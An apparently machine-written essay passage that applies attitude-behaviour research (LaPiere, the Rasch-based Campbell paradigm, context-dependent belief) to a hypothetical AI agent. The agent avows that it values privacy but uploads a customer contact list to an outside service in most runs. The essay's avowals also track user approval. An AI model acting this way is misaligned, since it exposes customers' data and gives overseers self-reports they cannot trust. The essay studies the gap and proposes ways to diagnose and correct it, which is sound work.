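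LaPiere's results have other possible explanations. A waiter may have served the couple while a manager answered the letter. The letter was also about Chinese people in general, while the waiter met two charming people who spoke unaccented English. Ajzen and Fishbein (1977) reviewed the research in *Attitude-Behavior Relations* and concluded that attitudes predict behaviour strongly only when both concern the same target and the same action. In a 1979 study of married women, described in the lecture slides, attitude to birth control in general had a correlation of 0.08 with use of the pill over the next two years, while attitude to using the pill during those two years had a correlation of 0.57.

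Asking the model "Do you value privacy?" is a poor way to predict whether it will upload a customer list to an outside service. The firm would do better to ask whether the model would upload the list to save time. If the model answered yes, the upload would be consistent with what it said.

LaPiere drew a different lesson from his study. He defined a social attitude as a pattern of behaviour, which gives deeds priority by definition, as the narrow reading of "choice" does. Dockery and Bedeian (1989), in *Attitudes versus actions*, argue that the gap he found was between attitudes in this sense and whatever a questionnaire measures. Sechrest (2010), in *Not all attitudes are created equal*, agrees that we can infer attitudes only from behaviour, but adds that what we infer then depends on what we count as behaviour.

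### A formula for disposition and cost

Campbell's idea had few followers until Kaiser, Byrka and Hartig (2010), in *Reviving Campbell's Paradigm for Attitude Research*, took it up again. They call gaps between attitudes and behaviour "empirical chimeras", and treat statements and deeds as responses that come from one disposition and differ in cost. Campbell had proposed a strict version, in which anyone who does a demanding thing also does every easier one. Kaiser and his co-authors replaced this with a probabilistic version, the Rasch model:

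$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \theta - \delta$$

Here $p$ is the probability that a person gives a certain response, $\theta$ is the strength of their disposition and $\delta$ is the difficulty of the response. The left side is the logarithm of the odds. *The impact of personal motivation on perceived effort and performance of pro-environmental behaviors* explains that a person whose disposition equals the difficulty is as likely to act as not, and that a stronger disposition makes the act more likely.

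In the privacy case, an avowal rate of 95% corresponds to log-odds of 2.94, and a protection rate of 40% to log-odds of −0.41. One disposition can produce both if protecting the data costs 3.35 more than avowing privacy. (By the same measure, refusing the Chinese couple in person cost about 8 more than refusing by letter, if all the establishments were equally prejudiced.)

Suppose further training raises the disposition $\theta$ by 1 and leaves the costs unchanged. The model would then avow privacy about 98% of the time, up 3 percentage points, and protect the data about 64% of the time, up 24 points. Someone who tracked only the avowals would think the training had almost no effect.

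One disposition can fit any two rates if we choose the costs afterwards, so its fit to the rates of 95% and 40% is no evidence for it. The formula makes a testable prediction only when something changes $\theta$ without changing the costs. Both log-odds should then move by the same amount.

The invented ablation results fail this test badly. Ablating V cut protection from 40% to 10%, a fall of 1.79 in log-odds. If V were part of a single disposition behind both outputs, avowal should have dropped to about 76%, but it was still 93%. Ablating S cut avowal to 40%, which should have lowered protection to about 2%, but it was still 39%.

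A defender of the single disposition could reply that ablating S left the disposition alone but made it harder for the model to avow the value, perhaps because S is part of the mechanism the model uses to talk about itself. That could be true, but it needs separate evidence, such as a drop in the model's statements about its other values too. Otherwise the defender can explain away any result by changing how hard avowal is assumed to be.

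For risk-taking, the steering results of Kocielnik and colleagues are evidence of the same kind, since most directions moved words or actions but not both. The pattern was the same when the researchers measured the effects in log-odds, the scale on which the formula predicts equal shifts for a yes-or-no response, so it wasn't just because some responses were too close to 0% or 100% to move. They could also push words and actions in opposite directions, which can't happen if both depend on a single $\theta$, because it would have to rise and fall at once.

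The result may not extend beyond risk-taking. In Gemma, steering along one preference direction shifted both the model's choices and its stated willingness, as Campbell would expect.

### Is the disposition anything more than a summary?

If researchers infer a disposition from someone's behaviour and then use it to explain the same behaviour, they have explained nothing. Campbell saw this problem himself. Kaiser and Wilson (2019) answer it in *The Campbell Paradigm as a Behavior-Predictive Reinterpretation of the Classical Tripartite Model* by estimating the disposition from some responses and using it to predict others.

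They tried this on survey data from the 1984 US presidential election, in which Ronald Reagan beat Walter Mondale. They combined 44 opinions and feelings about the candidates into one scale from pro-Reagan to pro-Mondale. A person's position on this scale before the election accounted for 72.0% of the variation in how people later said they had voted, as measured by Nagelkerke's $R^2$.

Kaiser and Wilson also tested whether people had a single attitude or separate attitudes to Reagan and Mondale. The model with two attitudes fitted the 44 answers significantly better. The correlation between the two attitudes was −0.44, whereas a single scale would require one close to −1. But the two attitudes together accounted for 74.5% of the variation in reported votes, hardly more than one did. So one attitude is enough to predict votes, but a campaign manager deciding whether to praise Reagan or attack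 Mondale needs both.

The votes were self-reported, so this example shows only that people's statements predict what they later say they did. Kaiser and Wilson also concede that their 44 items didn't differ much in difficulty. Researchers could run a better test on an AI agent, because they can log its tool calls. They could estimate $\theta$ from what it says about its own values and how it advises users, and then predict how often it uploads personal data.

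The formula also implies that a stronger disposition should matter as much for difficult behaviour as for easy behaviour. *Attitudes and Defaults Save Lives and Protect the Environment Jointly and Compensatorily* (Kaiser, Arnold and Otto, 2014) reports a test of this with 3,338 people. Environmental attitude had a correlation of 0.54 with environmentally friendly behaviour, and the difficulty of the behaviour made no difference. This held for behaviours that between 5% and 95% of people engaged in. The privacy avowal, at 95%, is at the edge of that range. Nearly every model would make it, so it does little to distinguish between models. A question that fewer models answer favourably, such as whether they would miss a deadline to protect someone's data, should distinguish between them better.

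Even a good fit wouldn't satisfy the causal criterion. Kaiser, Byrka and Hartig describe the link between an attitude and its expressions as "axiomatic rather than causal", and researchers usually fit the formula across many people. If careful developers train both the avowal and the protection into their models and careless developers train neither, a single disposition will fit 100 such models well. It will do so even if V produces the protection and S produces the avowal inside each model, which someone can find out only by intervening on a single model.

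### What could cost a model anything?

Kaiser and Wilson count effort, time, money and breaking social norms as costs. A language model doesn't get tired or pay for anything, so it isn't obvious what $\delta$ would be.

If a response counts as difficult only because models seldom give it, then "the model didn't protect the data because doing so was difficult" means only that models seldom protect data. Kaiser and Wilson avoid this by requiring researchers to predict the order of difficulty from an understanding of the behaviours, and then to check that the order holds across people.

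An older experiment, which Thomas (1978) describes in *Attitude Theory*, gives an example of such an ordering. De Fleur and Westie asked people whether they would pose for a photograph with a black person of the opposite sex. The subjects could then sign any of seven releases, which allowed different amounts of publicity. For the agent with the contact list, the steps might be keeping the list on the firm's computer when this requires one extra command, twenty extra commands, asking the firm for permission, and missing the deadline. If agents kept the list there less often at each step, across many models and many wordings of the task, "cost" would be a useful idea. If going from one extra command to twenty made no difference, the number of commands would not be a cost to the model, even if a person would find them tedious.

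What the agent loses by protecting the list will often be something else it values. Suppose it loses only speed. Then $\delta$ measures how much weight it gives to speed in that task, and a protection rate below 50% means that speed outweighs privacy there. Campbell's idea therefore only partly reconciles the original outputs. It reconciles the upload with "I value privacy", since the model may value privacy but upload the list because of what it would lose by protecting it. But the model also said that it ranks privacy *above* convenience, and if convenience is what it would lose, a protection rate of 40% is evidence that it doesn't rank them that way in this task.

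So a conflict remains if the model's words and actions have separate causes, or if what it says about its values concerns the same trade-off that the action tests.

### Giving different values to different settings

If a conflict survives, one natural response is to say that the model has one set of values when it answers questions and another when it cleans up files. Philosophers have developed similar views about belief. Rowbottom's *How Might Degrees of Belief Shift?* suggests that a person's confidence in a claim can change with the context, so that they sincerely assert it at one moment and act against it at another.

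Rowbottom's main example, taken from Schwitzgebel, is Kaipeng, who accepts the Stoics' arguments that death is not bad but trembles on the battlefield. Suppose Kaipeng's confidence that death is bad is 0.1 if death is a long way off and 0.9 if it is imminent. These two figures may never change. On the battlefield Kaipeng learns that death is imminent, so the higher one applies. Or the information might make no difference, and fear might raise his confidence directly. Rowbottom doesn't claim that this happens in every such case, only that it is a serious possibility.

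With values in place of beliefs, the agent might weigh privacy heavily when the prompt is a question about ethics and lightly when it is a task with a deadline. Most shifts in a language model would have to come from information in this way, because the prompt is the main thing that differs between two runs of the same network. Steering is the closest equivalent to a mood, because it changes how the model responds to the same prompt.

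Schwitzgebel objects that this leaves a person's general attitude undescribed. Rowbottom replies that attitudes may shift only when something specific triggers them, and that everything we say about people's beliefs has a limited scope anyway. He says that when a friend's self-esteem rises and falls with their moods, we tend to describe it as it is when they are calm.

I find this convention hard to apply to a model, because its calm state might be either an unhurried conversation, which would favour the avowal, or the routine file work an agent does all day, which would favour the upload.

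In a related proposal, "Fragmentation and Information Access" (2021), Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo argue that to predict what people do, we need to specify both what information they have and which purposes it is available for. Someone who can't think of an English word ending in "mt" will immediately agree that "dreamt" is one, so the information is available for checking an answer but not for finding one. A researcher could describe a model's values in the same way, using a table with separate rows for answering questions, giving advice and using tools.

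Anyone can remove any conflict from such a table by adding a row. If the agent protects contact lists on Mondays and uploads them on Tuesdays, we could say it has one set of values for Mondays and another for Tuesdays. Dividing values by setting is therefore useful only if it lets us predict something new. Researchers could change one feature of the prompt at a time, such as the deadline, the tools or the mention of real customers, until they found which one makes the agent give privacy less weight. They could then predict what the agent will do with a hospital's appointment book when the prompt has that feature, and check.

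Sometimes the relevant setting is a persona. If the model answers questions as a considerate assistant and handles files as a hurried contractor, asking it to stay in the assistant's role during the file task should raise the rate of protection. If the rate stays at 40%, the persona was the wrong explanation.

Psychologists have also proposed that a person can hold two attitudes to the same thing at once. *A New Explanation for the Attitude-Behavior Inconsistency Based on the Contextualized Attitude* describes one such theory, in which an automatic attitude and a conscious one jointly produce behaviour, with no trigger that switches between them. To tell whether a model fits this theory or one with a trigger, researchers could check whether both states are active in both settings.

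### Preferring the state with wider and steadier effects

Another approach is to compare how much of the model's behaviour each state affects. If V affected hundreds of different decisions and S affected only one stock sentence, it would be reasonable to call V the model's value and S a habit of speech.

Psychologists often judge people this way. *Environmental Attitudes in 28 European Countries Derived From Atheoretically Compiled Opinions and Self-Reports of Behavior* notes that to find out how committed someone is to protecting the environment, researchers have to look at many things they do, such as cycling, recycling cardboard and avoiding meat. Similarly, Thomas says that a person's attitude to religion is related to their religious behaviour as a whole, but tells us little about whether they will attend a particular service. A single upload, like a single missed service, is therefore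 weak evidence of an overall attitude.

James Woodward's "Causation in Biology" (2010) helps to make "does more" precise. Woodward calls a causal relationship stable if it still holds when background conditions change. He also discusses two senses of specificity. A cause may give fine control over its effect, as a radio's tuning dial does but its on/off switch doesn't, or it may have only one kind of effect.

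A state that represents how much privacy matters should be stable, and it should work more like the dial, so that more activity makes the model give up more to protect data. If it had only one kind of effect, it would be less likely to be a value, since we expect values to affect many kinds of behaviour. But broad effects aren't enough to show that something is a value. Removing a component that the network needs for grammar would disturb almost everything the model does, without showing that the model cares most about grammar.

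Under this approach, some of the evidence on risk favours avowals over actions, even though people think of avowals as shallow. The directions built from descriptions of a person changed answers to two very different questionnaires, while those built from a model's choices in one game hardly worked in the other game, so the states behind the words had the wider influence in that study. Huang and colleagues' tests of ten models favour choices instead, since rewording the prompts changed the models' questionnaire scores more than their choices in scenarios.

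The result also depends on how researchers count kinds of output. V may affect only one kind if "sending personal data" is a single category, but three if uploads, emails and database exports are separate. S has many more chances to have an effect in a chatbot that mostly writes text than in an agent that mostly runs commands. I don't see a neutral way of counting, though it would help if researchers fixed the list of kinds before they ran the experiment. And if one state has broad effects that vanish under pressure while the other has narrow effects that persist, researchers can't decide which to prefer from the measurements alone.

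### Letting the purpose decide

People ask what a model values because they want to do something with the answer, and different uses call for different evidence.

The best evidence of what the firm's agent will do with the next contact list is what it did with similar lists. This follows from Ajzen and Fishbein's point about matching target and action, not from deeds being more sincere than words. By the same reasoning, the best evidence of what the model will tell customers about privacy is what it has told them before.

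If the user who asked about privacy decided to trust the model because of its answer, they can judge its behaviour by that answer. The upload then counts as a failure, and a worse one if the agent usually uploads such lists.

A developer who wants to correct the model needs to know what causes its statements and actions. In the invented case, strengthening S would produce more reassuring sentences without changing the uploads, so the developer should work on V or on whatever competes with it. For this purpose, neither the sentences nor the uploads have priority, because both are effects of the underlying causes.

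These answers don't contradict each other, because they address different questions. Much of the time, it doesn't matter if none of them establishes what the model values, as Schwitzgebel's comparison with the unstable computer suggests.

But sometimes the purpose is to respect what the model values. Suppose a developer wants to let a model decline tasks that go against its values, in case it has interests that matter. If the model says it objects to a task but readily chooses it when offered alternatives, the developer can't resolve the conflict by asking which answer is more useful to the company. The developer needs to know whether the statement or the choice better reflects the model's values, which is the original question.

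### Showing the model the conflict

People who learn that they have acted against something they said often change either what they say or what they do. Perhaps a model would too, and we would then have more reason to count whichever it kept as its value.

Researchers could show the model its answer about privacy and the log of the upload, without hinting that either was wrong. The model might say that it shouldn't have uploaded the list, that its answer overstated how much it cares about privacy, or that it thought the firm owned the web service. The last explanation would remove the conflict, and researchers could check it by telling the model who owns the service before the next task.

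A model that tends to please whoever is talking to it will probably apologise, because most people expect an apology. Apologising is also easy, in Campbell's sense. So researchers should also run the test while the agent is working. They could show it the same two records halfway through a new file task, at a point where protecting the data would mean starting again.

An experiment on people gives another reason for caution. Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith (1959) had students do a very dull task and then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell the next person that it was interesting. Those who got $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable than those who got $20. The usual explanation is that $20 was a good enough reason to lie, while the students who got $1 couldn't take the lie back, so they reduced their discomfort by coming to like the task a bit more. Which side of a conflict is revised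 can depend on which is easier to change, and the revision may create an attitude that wasn't there before.

A revision also has to last beyond the conversation. If the agent can write notes for later sessions, researchers could see whether it writes "never send personal data to outside services" or "don't claim to put privacy first". They would then have to check whether it follows the note, because reminding models of their stated priorities often didn't help in Mahajan and colleagues' test.

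Interventions can show what drives the revision. If ablating V stops the agent from correcting its conduct, its concern for privacy drove the correction. If the agent corrects itself just as often without V but stops when researchers ablate S, it was probably responding to the person who showed it the log.

The test can also fail to settle the conflict. A model might reliably say in conversation that the upload was wrong, and then reliably upload the next list. Researchers would then have a second conflict between words and actions, like the one they were trying to settle.

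### The privacy case under each rule

To compare the rules, suppose we have some further findings about the same model. V affects how it handles personal data in files, emails and databases, with or without a deadline. S affects its avowals, its advice to users, the privacy policies it drafts and its refusals in chat, but these effects disappear when the user says they find privacy rules annoying. When researchers show the model the conflict in a chat, it says 90% of the time that the upload was wrong. When they show it the conflict during a new file task, it protects the data 45% of the time, compared with 40% before.

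| Rule | Verdict |
|---|---|
| One disposition, different costs | Doesn't apply, because ablating V or S changes one output and leaves the other almost as it was |
| Different values in different settings | Privacy counts for something in file work, and hardly at all when the model talks about its values |
| Wider and steadier effects | S affects more kinds of output and V is steadier, so the verdict depends on which matters more |
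| Purpose: predicting the next task | Expect an upload about 60% of the time |
| Purpose: holding the model to its word | The model should have kept the list on the firm's computer |
| Purpose: correcting the training | Strengthen V, since changing S would mostly change what the model says |
| Revision | The model sides with its avowal in chat and mostly with the upload at work |

The finding about settings is probably the most surprising. The ablations suggest that the model values privacy more when it is working, and nobody is asking about its values, than when it is talking about itself. Its outputs alone would suggest that it values privacy when it talks and speed when it works. V, the state that represents privacy, clearly affects how the model handles files but has almost no effect on what it says about itself. S looks like a concern for the user's approval, since its effects vanish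 when the user dislikes privacy rules.

More experiments would help with some of these disagreements. Researchers could test V and S on a longer list of outputs, or check whether the small change during the file task was more than chance. If S affected only a few stock phrases, the rule about wider and steadier effects would favour V, and the developer would have another reason to work on it.

Other disagreements would remain even if everything were measured. The firm expects another upload, the user thinks the model owes its customers better, and both are right. If the firm has to decide today whether to give the agent another list, it should rely on the 60% figure and either remove the agent's access to outside services or make it ask before using them.
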